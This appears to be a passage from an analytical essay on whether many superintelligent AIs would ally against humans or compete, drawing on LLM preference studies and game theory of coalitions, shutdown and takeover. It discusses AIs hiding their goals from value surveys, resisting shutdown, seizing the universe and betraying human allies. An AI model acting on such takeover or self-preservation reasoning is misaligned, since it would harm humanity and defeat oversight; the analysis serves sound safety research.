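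This does not prove that GPT-4o has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny favouring one country if asked directly. Similarly, a manager who claims to treat all staff equally may still promote only people from the same university. Khan and colleagues also calculated their scores differently, and they tested only countries, so GPT-4o's apparent preference for AIs over some humans might remain even if it were given a neutral option. But their result means we can't infer a model's values from forced choices alone.

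Khan and colleagues found the same kind of instability in five leading LLMs, using 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found a similar problem in economic choices. Models mostly chose coherently between investments, but often favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its label or its position on the list.

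Defenders of *Utility Engineering* can reply that its method averages over the order of the options, and that its results held up under changes of wording and translation into other languages. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore made a more substantial change by varying the task the model was doing when it had to choose. They repeated part of the original study with 50 outcomes and five LLMs. They either asked the question on its own or had the model answer it as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog. Since the weights stayed the same, this also tests how far copies of one model differ when they do different work.

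The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means exactly the same order. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly in the ranking between at least two of the tasks. Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For a typical pair, the highest rate across the five tasks was about two and a half times the lowest.

The rankings most relevant here, those of human lives and of the model's own survival, were among the least stable. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video blog and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.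 If its preferences changed, two copies of the model could take different sides on a question about AIs and humans because one was writing an essay and the other a news article.

### Comparing developers in 2026

Newer models still have coherent preferences by the standard test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the test on seven LLMs, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities they calculated correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for checking. But a model's preferences can be very coherent and still differ from every other model's, so comparing models from different developers requires other evidence.

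*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places LLMs and people on the same map, according to how much weight each gives to ten values. The LLMs are close together at the edge of the region that people occupy, and they vary less than any human population in the study. The large models that companies keep private are near people with an optimistic and open-minded outlook, while smaller models that anyone can download are more scattered. In the comparison with darts, the large models' darts have landed close together and away from the centre, but still on the board. (The map squeezes ten dimensions into two, so distances on it are only a rough guide.)

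Khan and colleagues found a larger gap between LLMs and humans. They asked models to answer survey questions as people from particular countries would. Even with the better of two prompts, the models' answers differed from people's answers by almost twice as much, on average, as answers from people in different countries differed from each other. But the models answered erratically, which is evidence against their sharing values with each other as well as with humans.

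In most of these studies, models state their preferences but don't have to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 LLMs from ten providers a choice between two tasks, and each model then had to start the one it chose. In one experiment the tasks were questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another they were pieces of work from various occupations.

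The models largely agreed about which types of question they preferred, with a typical rank correlation of about 0.79 between any two models. Nearly all liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgments or recommending products. They agreed less about the occupational tasks, where the correlation was usually between 0.5 and 0.6 but close to zero for a few pairs. Models of similar capability tended to agree with each other.

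Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they wrote similar essays. Of 400 essays, 84 per cent were contemplative, often about memory or attention. But when the models could also use a computer and search the web, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

The models shared some preferences that no developer would have wanted. Most avoided tedious work, although companies sell them partly to do it. Real estate ranked last among the occupational sectors, for no obvious reason. Almost every model preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection it produced in its free time. So AI training can produce the same strange values repeatedly, at least on a small scale. Wang and colleagues could not test where the preferences came from, because they lacked access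 to versions of the models from before fine-tuning. A dislike of real estate is also very different from a goal that could motivate an AI to take over the world.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that more capable models had more coherent preferences. For questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67. It weakened to −0.60 when they left out the models that were strongly biased towards whichever option came first or second. For occupational tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

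Wang and colleagues report that Huang and co-authors (2026) found LLMs from different developers almost perfectly consistent in the values they stated, and much more so than humans. The models' behaviour often departed from those values. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that all the models it covered were averse to risk, but some much more than others.

AIs with the same goal could still disagree about whether to attempt a takeover if they had different attitudes to risk. Suppose two AIs both want more paperclips and can either settle for a certain 40 million or attempt a takeover, with a 50 per cent chance of 100 million and a 50 per cent chance of none. An AI whose utility is the number of paperclips (in millions) prefers the takeover, because its expected utility is 50, compared with 40 for settling. An AI whose utility is the square root of that number prefers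 to settle, because settling gives a utility of about 6.3 (√40) and the takeover gives an expected utility of 5 (half of √100).

### From stated preferences to final values

These studies give us good reason to think that current AIs' values are related. LLMs from competing companies rank many outcomes similarly and share some odd preferences. It is much harder to say what a future superintelligence would want for its own sake.

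A stated preference may not affect what a model does. In open-ended questions, the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested picked the option with the highest utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' performance by using outcomes the models preferred as incentives, and found no reliable effect. An AI that will not work harder for an outcome it claims to prefer probably will not risk joining a conspiracy for it.

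It is also hard to tell from a survey whether a model values something as an end or as a means. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models value some situations for what they are likely to lead to. If two models both rank avoiding shutdown highly, their answers would look the same whether they value survival as an end or as a means to completely different goals.

Future AIs might also hide what they want. If twenty AIs had unrelated goals but all pretended to have the values their developers reward, a survey would find almost perfect agreement. We would therefore expect high similarity whether AIs had the same values or shared only a reason to lie. Deception doesn't explain the results so far very well, since a model trying to look harmless would be unlikely to rank its own wellbeing above that of an ordinary American. But it becomes a better explanation as AIs come to understand why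 humans are asking about their values.

Even if today's models answer honestly, we can learn from their answers only about AIs trained the way they were. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to have the preferences of a simulated assembly of US citizens. This reduced its political bias, including in situations that the retraining had not covered. If developers can change a model's preferences on purpose, developers with different aims can also make their models less alike. Models may therefore keep the values they now share only as long as companies keep training them in similar ways.

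## Whether needing the same resources makes AIs allies or rivals

AIs with unrelated final values would still need some of the same things. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, starts from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's claim that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would, by default, have reasons to gather computing power and other resources. This claim is an early version of the instrumental convergence thesis. Needing the same resources can make AIs rivals, like two collectors bidding for one painting, so the thesis doesn't by itself imply that they would band together to take resources from humans.

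### Steel, shutdown and new competitors

A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser are rivals for steel, because neither can use a tonne that the other has already used. Both can keep running at once, but avoiding shutdown gives them a common interest only to the extent that humans might shut them down together. If humans switch off just the staple maximiser, the paperclip maximiser loses nothing and gains some steel. Similarly, two workers have a reason to campaign together if their factory might close, but if the manager plans to dismiss just one of them, each would prefer it to be the other.

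The AIs might also want to stop humans from building more superintelligences. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason for an AI to kill humans in a Twitter debate with Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora. D'Angelo replied that stopping humans from building AIs would be much easier than killing everyone. David Xu, who joined the debate, thought that for a sufficiently powerful AI, killing humans would be the easiest way to stop them.

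This common interest is real but may be weak. Suppose two AIs expect to get half the universe each, and humans are about to build a third that would take an equal share. Each of the first two would lose a sixth of the universe. With twenty AIs, each would lose only about a quarter of one per cent of the universe to a newcomer, and each could leave the work of stopping it to the other nineteen. An AI would also welcome a newcomer that shared its values. If the first two AIs were a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, and the third also maximised paperclips, the share of the universe devoted to paperclips would rise from a half to two thirds, and only the staple maximiser would object.

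Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of agents that want resources. In its summary, *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, says the model predicts that intelligent agents will trade and cooperate only while this gets them more than taking the resources by force. So to predict whether two AIs that need the same resources will be allies, we also have to know what each could get by fighting.

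### The constant-sum dispute

In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky claimed that the AIs could gain by cooperating unless their utility functions were exact opposites. Cannell disagreed, arguing that two AIs with randomly chosen, far-reaching goals would almost certainly conflict because each would seek power over the same universe. He called reality "a strictly zero sum game for them" and said any alliance would last only until one AI could overpower the other.

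In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what others lose. In a chess tournament, for example, the winner of a game gets one point and the loser gets none, or they draw and get half a point each. A zero-sum game is a constant-sum game whose total is zero. The difference doesn't affect how anyone should play, since subtracting half a point from each player's score would make every chess game zero-sum and leave the best strategy the same.

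The commenter TekhneMakre replied that two AIs facing humans are not in a constant-sum game. Both would rather kill all the humans and toss a coin for the universe than give the humans more time to switch them both off. In a constant-sum game, neither AI would care which happened, because its rival's equal chance at the universe would cancel out the value of its own. Yudkowsky later endorsed TekhneMakre's replies.

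The table shows the payoffs to the two AIs, with AI 1's first. In the middle column, each AI cares only about whether it controls the future. In the right-hand column, each AI considers its rival's control as bad as its own control is good.

| Outcome | Rival's control worth 0 | Rival's control worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 1 controls the future | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| AI 2 controls the future | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
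| Humans shut down both | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The payoffs in the right-hand column always add up to 0, so it describes a constant-sum game. The middle column does not describe one, because both AIs can lose at once.

To see how this affects the motive to cooperate, let q be the probability that humans shut down both AIs if the AIs do not cooperate. Suppose that cooperating removes this risk, and that if they are not shut down, each AI has an even chance of controlling the future. This calculation, like the others in this section, is an illustration. In the middle column, cooperating is worth 1/2 to each AI and not cooperating is worth (1−q)/2. If q is 0.2, these values are 0.5 and 0.4. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 0. In the right-hand column, cooperating gives each AI an even chance of 1 or −1, which averages 0. Not cooperating also averages 0, so an AI with these values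 has no reason to help remove the threat.

The calculation assumes that humans shut down both AIs or neither. If they instead decide about each AI separately, each has a probability q of being shut down, and one that survives alone gets everything. Not cooperating is then worth (1−q)(q + (1−q)/2), or (1−q²)/2. With q at 0.2 this is 0.48, so cooperating gains an AI only 0.02 instead of 0.1. If humans were certain to shut down exactly one of the two, chosen at random, each AI would expect 1/2 whether it cooperated or not. The AIs have less reason to unite when shutting down one makes humans less likely to shut down the other.

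Cannell accepted that the game in the middle column is not constant-sum, but said it was not the game he had in mind. He thought somebody always wins in the long run, so an outcome in which neither AI gets the universe makes sense only if humans get it. In that case humans are a third player and the total is constant.

This doesn't rescue his original claim. When three people divide £100 by majority vote, the total is always £100, yet any two can agree to take £50 each and leave the third with nothing. Two AIs can likewise gain at humans' expense even if the three payoffs always add up to the same total. But as Cannell pointed out, an AI and humans can also gain at the other AI's expense.

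### Values that make a rival's success worse than shutdown

Most values would fall between the two columns of the table. If an AI values its rival's control at v, cooperating is worth (1+v)/2 and not cooperating is worth (1−q)(1+v)/2, so it gains q(1+v)/2 by cooperating. With q at 0.2, the gain is 0.1 when v is 0 and 0.01 when v is −0.9. If v is below −1, the AI would rather have humans shut down both AIs than take an even chance against its rival.

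Exactly opposed goals would make v equal to −1, but random goals are almost never exact opposites. Developers might try to build a pair of opposed AIs on purpose. Yudkowsky thought this would take far more control over utility functions than current training methods give. Cannell thought inverting a goal was easy, but agreed that this didn't make the plan useful.

An AI could also care about its position relative to others. If its utility is its own share of the universe minus its rival's share, it is in the right-hand column of the table, even if neither AI objects to what the other wants to build. Competitions can encourage this attitude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses tournaments between programs, like the ones the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran to study cooperation. If the organisers reward programs by rank,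 a program can benefit from another's failure just because the other then drops below it. But with more than two competitors, those that care about rank can still form alliances, since two of them can both rise by pushing down a third.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, consider AIs that want to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least in some conditions. They suggest four ways in which training could produce spite:

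- A reputation for spite can make others give in to an AI's demands, so training may reward it.
- Harming competitors may directly raise an AI's chance of selection, if developers keep only the best performer in a group.
- An AI may learn spite from people who retaliate even when it does them no good.
- A milder tendency, such as a habit of punishing cheats, may generalise badly to new situations.

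These mechanisms are possible, but Macé and colleagues do not estimate how often they would operate. They point out that few humans have a general desire to do serious harm to others, while the desire to punish wrongdoing is found everywhere. If AIs were like people in this respect, most would not object to a rival's success as such. A vengeful AI would object if the rival had wronged it, which could make an alliance more stable by making betrayal more dangerous. Spite towards humans would also help an AI coalition.

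AIs with no reason to unite against a common threat are probably rare. AIs that somewhat dislike a rival's success are easier to imagine, especially if developers train them by making them compete, and they would still have a motive to cooperate, though a weaker one. Humans would be unwise to encourage spite in the hope of preventing a coalition. Macé and colleagues warn that a spiteful AI has less reason to avoid a destructive war, because it values the damage to the other side, and that it may want to cause harm for its own sake.

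### Diminishing returns

The calculations so far assume that an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, so it would be just as happy with a coin toss for the whole universe as with half of it for certain. Many people would prefer the certain half. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon pointed out that two sides with this preference can both gain by splitting the universe instead of gambling for it.

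Suppose two AIs are dividing the universe, and each one's utility is the square root of its share. A guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each AI, while a coin toss for everything is worth 0.5. Their utilities add up to about 1.41 if they split the universe evenly and to 1 if either takes it all, so the game is not constant-sum. This is true even if nobody threatens the AIs and a war between them would destroy nothing.

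We can also work out what share of the universe each AI would accept instead of fighting. If a share x is worth √x to an AI, and it would win a war for the whole universe with probability p, then the war is worth p to it and it would prefer any share larger than p². An AI with an even chance of winning would accept anything over a quarter of the universe.

| Stronger AI's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker AI would accept | Left to divide |
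|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |

If the AIs valued resources in proportion to their amount, the smallest shares they would accept would add up to the whole universe in every row, with nothing left over. With diminishing returns, evenly matched AIs have much to gain from peace, but the gain shrinks as one becomes more certain of victory. This fits the argument in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) that, among AIs that might attack humans, one with a lower chance of winning is less of a threat and also has less motive to fight instead of cooperating. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a research paper on paying AIs not to rebel, also acknowledges that diminishing returns would not restrain an AI that was almost sure to win.

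Salamon argued that most AIs we could design would, in some sense, get sharply diminishing returns from extra resources. She considered AIs that want as many copies as possible of some genome, up to a limit n. If n is small, the AI would prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to make n copies. If n is about the number of copies the universe can hold, it would prefer the gamble. If n is vastly larger, the AI's best chance is that strange physics will give it access to far more resources, and it might stake everything on finding out. Even this AI might settle for a modest share, because a share a thousand times larger would not make its experiments a thousand times more likely to succeed.

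*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that many of AIs' unintended motives will take few resources to satisfy, such as a desire for reward without any wish to influence the world. Two AIs with motives like these would have little to fight about, and little reason to unite against humans who were willing to give them what they wanted.

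But Cannell's claim was only about AIs with far-reaching goals, which he considered the ones that matter. A few ambitious AIs among the twenty could start a war even if the rest were easily satisfied. Forethought acknowledges that training may push AIs towards ambition, because many training tasks require acquiring resources. Diminishing returns are a good reason to doubt that every pair of AIs must fight, but some still might.

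### An alliance that ends in a fight

TekhneMakre pointed out that the question had been about AIs that humans might still shut down. Cannell replied that he had been imagining humans with no power, because the discussion was about twenty AIs much smarter than people. If humans pose no threat, q is 0 and each AI expects 1/2 whether or not it cooperates. On this point, the two were mostly describing different situations. Cannell's situation is no better for humans, because AIs that don't need to unite against humans can ignore them while competing for everything humans own.

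Cannell also argued that the allied AIs would eventually fight each other, because one would become strong enough to destroy the other with little loss to itself. He compared them with Germany and Japan, which he thought would have fought each other if they had won the Second World War. He may well be right, but such a war would have done little to help the countries they had already conquered.

But the prospect of a later war could break up an alliance sooner. The earlier calculation assumed that cooperating would not affect an AI's chance of winning afterwards. Suppose an AI would have an even chance against its rival if it stayed out of the campaign against humans, but only a 40 per cent chance if it took part, because it would lose some machines and reveal its methods to its ally. Taking part is then worth 0.4 and staying out is worth (1−q)/2, so the AI should take part only if the threat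 from humans, q, is greater than 0.2. If the AI expected humans to keep its rival in check, it might even want to protect them.

The AIs might instead agree to divide the universe and never fight. TekhneMakre gave two reasons for them to want this besides diminishing returns. A war might destroy both sides, and it would use up energy they could have spent on their goals. Cannell thought mutual destruction very improbable. He also expected the war to be fought on Earth, so the energy wasted would be trivial compared with the resources of the galaxy.

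If Cannell is right about the size of these losses, they give AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount only a weak reason for peace. Suppose a war would waste a billionth of what the winner gets. Two evenly matched AIs would each gain half a billionth by splitting everything instead of fighting, so either would prefer to fight if it believed its chance of winning was even slightly better than half. AIs with diminishing returns to resources would have a much stronger reason to divide the universe, provided each could trust the other to keep the agreement after the balance of power changed.

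### Whether AIs would pursue what they need

Everything above assumes that an AI will go after whatever would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this does not follow. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
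- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, the usefulness of power doesn't show that AIs would disempower humanity to get it. Showing that AIs will be misaligned isn't enough either, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous.

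Thorstad thinks extreme misalignment needs a better argument than it has received. Many standard examples of goals going wrong involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Language models understand much more about what people want than these systems do. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence about superintelligences, since an AI hiding its goals would have given the same answer.

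His criticism of formal arguments is more persuasive. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published a theorem that many people cite as showing that most AIs would resist shutdown. In their example, an agent can enter one of two rooms, each with several states it can visit, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. If it values shutdown at 3, the best states in the left room at 2 and the best states in the right room at 1, it will choose shutdown. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the best states on the right, it will go right instead. The theorem shows that, across all such rearrangements, at least as many lead the agent to enter a room as to choose shutdown, because the rooms contain more states that could receive the highest value.

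Thorstad objects that we learn little about how likely each rearrangement is by counting them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of rearranging his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to become one. Similarly, we need to know which values training tends to produce before we can say whether an AI would accept shutdown.

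He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Counting states in the same way implies that most agents would choose to spend eternity there, so we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because an intelligent agent would treat all these states as much the same, then counting states is also a poor guide to how it would view shutdown.

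Finally, Thorstad argues that resistance to shutdown is the wrong thing to prove. It would make an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity harder to stop, but we would still need a reason to think that an AI would try to do that.

If Thorstad is right, the fact that each AI would be safer if humans could not shut it down doesn't show that each would join the others in taking that power away from humans, as the argument for a coalition requires. The opening case partly avoids this problem by assuming that none of the twenty AIs gives any weight to human welfare, so concern for humans can't hold them back. Thorstad's argument is then mostly a reason to doubt that we will ever face twenty such AIs. But even an AI that did not care about human welfare might refuse to join because it cared about obeying the law or keeping its promises.

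Thorstad's objection also applies to the case for rivalry. Cannell expects war because any AI with far-reaching goals would find power useful, but an AI that would not overthrow humans to get more steel might not attack another AI for it either. Thorstad's critique therefore does not support the hope that AIs will be too busy fighting each other to threaten humans.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A lone superintelligence might well have such a chance, and so might twenty acting together, but one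 of twenty evenly matched rivals would not.

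## Choosing an ally when there are three sides

Cannell's model of two AIs and humanity gives no reason to expect any one of the three possible two-against-one alliances over the others. If we knew nothing else about the two AIs, humans would have a two in three chance of being in the winning pair. If there were twenty AIs, each as strong as humanity, and it took eleven parties to win, humans would have an 11 in 21 chance of being among the eleven.

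An AI choosing an ally would want to know how much each candidate would add to its chance of winning, how large a share each would demand, and what each might do after they won. Game theorists and social scientists have studied choices like this since the mid-twentieth century, mostly with parliaments and parlour games in mind.

### Why every division can be upset

Suppose there are two AIs, A and B, and any two of the three sides can take everything from the third. If A and B agree to take half each, humans can offer A 60 per cent and keep 40 for themselves, and A gains by switching. B now has nothing, so it can offer humans 50 per cent, which they prefer to 40. That leaves A with nothing, but A can win B back by offering it 55 per cent. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by leaving out the third side.

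Game theorists call this an empty core. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away and sharing what it can get for itself. A and B could together take everything, so their shares in any core division must add up to at least 1, and the same goes for the other two pairs. Adding up these three conditions counts every share twice, so the three shares must total at least 1.5, but there is only one universe to divide. In *The Core*, Narahari (2012) works through the same game with three players and a prize of 300, and asks students to prove that the core is empty in every constant-sum game where players can gain by cooperating. So if Cannell is right that AIs and humans are in a constant-sum game, an alliance between the AIs is no more secure than one with humans.

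This changes if one party is indispensable. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a rule for games in which each coalition can take either everything or nothing. A player has a veto if it belongs to every winning coalition. The core is empty exactly when no player has a veto, and if some players do, everyone else gets nothing in the core. For example, if humans became so weak that neither AI could win with only their help, A and B would both have a veto and humans would get nothing.

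Humans could also lose out by having only one possible ally. If A can win with either partner, but B and humans can never work together, no alliance can win without A. B and humans will then compete to be A's partner by accepting smaller and smaller shares, until A gets everything. Humans who ruled out ever dealing with B would therefore get worse terms from A.

The parties may stop switching sides even when the core is empty. Narahari points out that a binding agreement can stop members from leaving for a better offer. Even without one, they may stay because they fear that further bargaining will leave them worse off. Three AIs or governments that could make binding agreements might be stuck with whichever alliance formed first. Cannell's prediction that alliances between AIs will be temporary therefore depends on AIs being unable to make such agreements.

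### Why the strong may prefer a weak ally

In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow tried to predict, from relative strength alone, which two members of a group of three would ally. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates his theory mathematically. Caplow assumed that each member wants to control as many of the others as possible, that the stronger partner in an alliance controls the weaker one, and that allies can add their strengths.

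Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a strength of 3 and humans have a strength of 1. If A allies with B, they control humans, but A does not control B. If A allies with humans, it controls humans as the stronger partner, and the alliance lets it control B too. The same is true for B, so Caplow's theory predicts that one of the AIs will ally with humans rather than with the other AI.

Vinacke and Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with a board game, and Shenoy reports the results. Each player moved forward by the roll of a die multiplied by their strength, and the first to finish won 100 points. At any time two players could agree how to share the prize, pool their strengths and move as one for the rest of the game. In 90 games with one weak player and two equally strong ones, the weak player joined an alliance 64 times. The strong players allied with each other only 15 times, and nobody formed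 an alliance in the other 11 games.

The sociologist William Gamson suggested another reason to prefer weak allies. He assumed that people expect a share of the winnings in proportion to what they contribute. A would then expect half the winnings in an alliance with B, but three quarters in an alliance with humans. Each player should therefore favour the winning coalition with the smallest total strength.

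These results are encouraging for humans, but they depend on the rules of the game. Any two players were certain to beat the third, so a weak ally was as useful as a strong one. Players also could not cheat or attack an ally after winning.

### How large a winning coalition should be

In 1962, the political scientist William Riker applied similar reasoning to larger groups. He argued that people form coalitions just large enough to be confident of winning, because any further members would take a share of the prize without being needed (Damiani 2026, *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*). A coalition that would stop winning if any member left is called a minimal winning coalition.

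Riker's principle is a problem for Yudkowsky's prediction that all twenty superintelligences will cooperate. If any eleven of them could defeat everybody else, the principle implies that eleven would exclude the other nine AIs as well as humans. Each of the eleven would then get about 9.1 per cent of the universe instead of 5 per cent.

Yudkowsky could reply that fighting nine superintelligences is much more dangerous than fighting humans. If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it should prefer the eleven-member coalition only if that coalition has more than a 55 per cent chance of winning. If its utility is the square root of its share, the chance must exceed 74 per cent. Riker's principle also assumes a zero-sum game, in which the AIs have nothing to gain by avoiding a war. The economist Martin Shubik, who reviewed Riker's manuscript for the publisher, thought much of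 the analysis would hold without this assumption. But Damiani notes that Riker's argument was largely verbal and not a general proof.

Riker expected people to form larger coalitions when they have poor information. In his example, 51 of 101 players are needed to win, and two blocs of 48 compete for the five independent players. Each bloc needs three of them but cannot be sure who will accept, so it may try to recruit four or five. Similarly, AIs that were unsure of their rivals' strength might want humans on their side as insurance. If they could judge one another's strength accurately, they would have less reason to make concessions to allies they might not need.

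### An illustration in which the stronger side can lose

In a real conflict the stronger side does not always win, which makes a powerful ally more valuable than it was in the board game. Suppose again that A and B have 3 units of power each and humans have 1. Suppose also that an alliance's chance of winning equals its share of the total power, and that the losers get nothing. These assumptions and the calculations based on them are only illustrative.

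If A allies with B and they split the universe equally, A can expect 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7 of the universe, or about 43 per cent. If A allies with humans and they take a share h, A can expect 4/7 × (1−h), which is more than 3/7 if h is less than a quarter. A can therefore do better with humans, even though B contributes three times as much power, because B would take half the universe.

A could also fight alone, with a 3/7 chance of winning everything, so allying with B and splitting the winnings equally would gain it nothing on average. Humans fighting alone would have a 1/7 chance. Allying with A for a quarter of the winnings would also be worth 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7 to them. If everyone valued resources in proportion to their amount, a quarter would therefore be both the most A would offer humans and the least they would accept.

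But most people care much more about surviving than about owning a quarter of the universe. If humans asked for only 1 per cent, they and A could both gain from an alliance. A could expect about 57 per cent of the universe instead of 43, and humans' chance of being on the winning side would rise from 14 to 57 per cent.

The result is different if A is cautious, for example, if its utility is the square root of its share. An alliance with B is then worth 6/7 × √(1/2), or about 0.61. An alliance with humans is worth 4/7 × √(1−h), which is only about 0.57 even if humans ask for nothing. A therefore prefers a 6/7 chance of half the universe to a 4/7 chance of all of it. So the diminishing returns that give AIs a reason not to fight each other can also make them prefer each other to humans as allies.

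A cautious AI would like to avoid fighting humans too. If nobody fought, and A and B took 49 per cent each and left humans 2 per cent, A's utility would be 0.70, compared with 0.61 if it joined B in attacking humans. If A could trust everyone to keep the peace, it would prefer peace as long as humans asked for less than about 27 per cent.

In the next table, human power declines while A and B keep 3 units each. The table gives the share that humans would have to stay below for A to ally with them rather than B.

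| Human power | A values resources in proportion | A's utility is the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 28% |
| 1 | 25% | A prefers B even if humans ask for nothing |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | A prefers B even if humans ask for nothing |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | A prefers B even if humans ask for nothing |

If A is cautious, it stops considering humans as allies when their power falls below about 1.24, or 17 per cent of the total. If A values resources in proportion to their amount, it will always accept humans who ask for a small enough share of them, but the largest share it will give up falls towards zero as humans get weaker. In the last row, humans' help adds less than 0.2 percentage points to A's chance of winning.

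Helping humans could easily take more than that. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, pointed out in a 2022 exchange with Hanson that an AI at war with other AIs might benefit from not having to worry about harming humans. If A had to keep its attacks away from cities and use some of its machines to protect people, humans could become a burden to it even while they still had some power.

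### What happens after the victory

So far we have assumed that allies keep their bargain after they win. Suppose instead that A expects to fight B afterwards, with an even chance of winning. An alliance with B is then worth 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7 to A, whether or not A is cautious. Because humans are too weak to be much of a threat later, a cautious A now prefers them as allies if they ask for less than 7/16 of the universe, or about 44 per cent.

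This also makes humans easier to betray. After defeating B, A would have a three in four chance of winning a fight with humans for their share. If A were cautious, it would not risk everything to gain a small share, so it would keep its bargain with humans if their share was less than 7/16. But if human power had fallen to 0.1, A would have a 97 per cent chance of winning, and it would keep the bargain only if humans' share was less than about 6 per cent.

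Kokotajlo raised a similar problem for alliances with more members. All the AIs except one might join with humans to defeat the last one, but then they would have to decide whom to attack next. He expects AIs to gain power quickly relative to humans, so humans will have less to offer each time the allies face this choice.

### Opposing the strongest or joining it

If one party becomes much stronger than the rest, the others can combine against it or try to side with it. Scholars of international relations call these strategies balancing and bandwagoning.

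In Vinacke and Arkoff's experiment, the two weaker players allied far more often when they were stronger together than the third player. When one player was stronger than either of two equal opponents but weaker than both combined, the two weaker players allied in 64 of 90 games. When one player was stronger than the other two combined, they allied in only 7 of 90. The strongest player allied with one of them in 21 of those games, and nobody formed an alliance in the other 62.

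Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2026 that AIs would combine against any AI that tried to dominate the rest. He compared them with people playing multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*. A large empire grows faster than a small one, so the leading player would eventually win if nobody interfered. The other players realise this and join forces to contain the leader, and the game often settles into two alliances of almost equal strength. Millidge thinks AIs would do the same, because an AI that could defeat any one rival might still lose to several at once.

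His argument assumes that the leader does not grow too fast. Suppose one AI has a power of 2 and doubles it every month, while four rivals each have a power of 1 and double it every two months. Together the rivals start with twice the leader's power, but the leader matches their combined power after two months. The rivals would have to notice the danger, agree on a plan and attack before then.

Two alliances of almost equal strength could be good for humans, because even a weak party might decide which alliance wins. In Riker's example, the five independent players have less than 5 per cent of the votes, but both blocs need them. Humans could decide the winner only if they had more power than the difference between the two AI alliances, and they might have to compete with minor AIs for that role. Millidge also pointed out that the AIs could agree to divide the universe according to their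 strength, and neither side would then need humans to break a tie.

*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) compares the situation to nuclear deterrence. A superintelligence that tried to take over should expect the others to attack it, even if none of them cared about humans. It might therefore avoid gathering enough resources to attract attention. The post concedes that the AIs might instead join together against humanity. Deterrence would protect humans only if attacking them gave one AI an advantage over the rest, and the AIs could prevent that by dividing what humans have equally.

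### What humans could offer

At first, an AI might have several reasons to want humans on its side:

- Humans own the data centres, power stations and chip factories, so they could give one AI more computing power and its rival less.
- People do most of the physical work that keeps factories and data centres running.
- Governments could give an AI legal standing, which would let it own property, make contracts and ask courts to enforce them.
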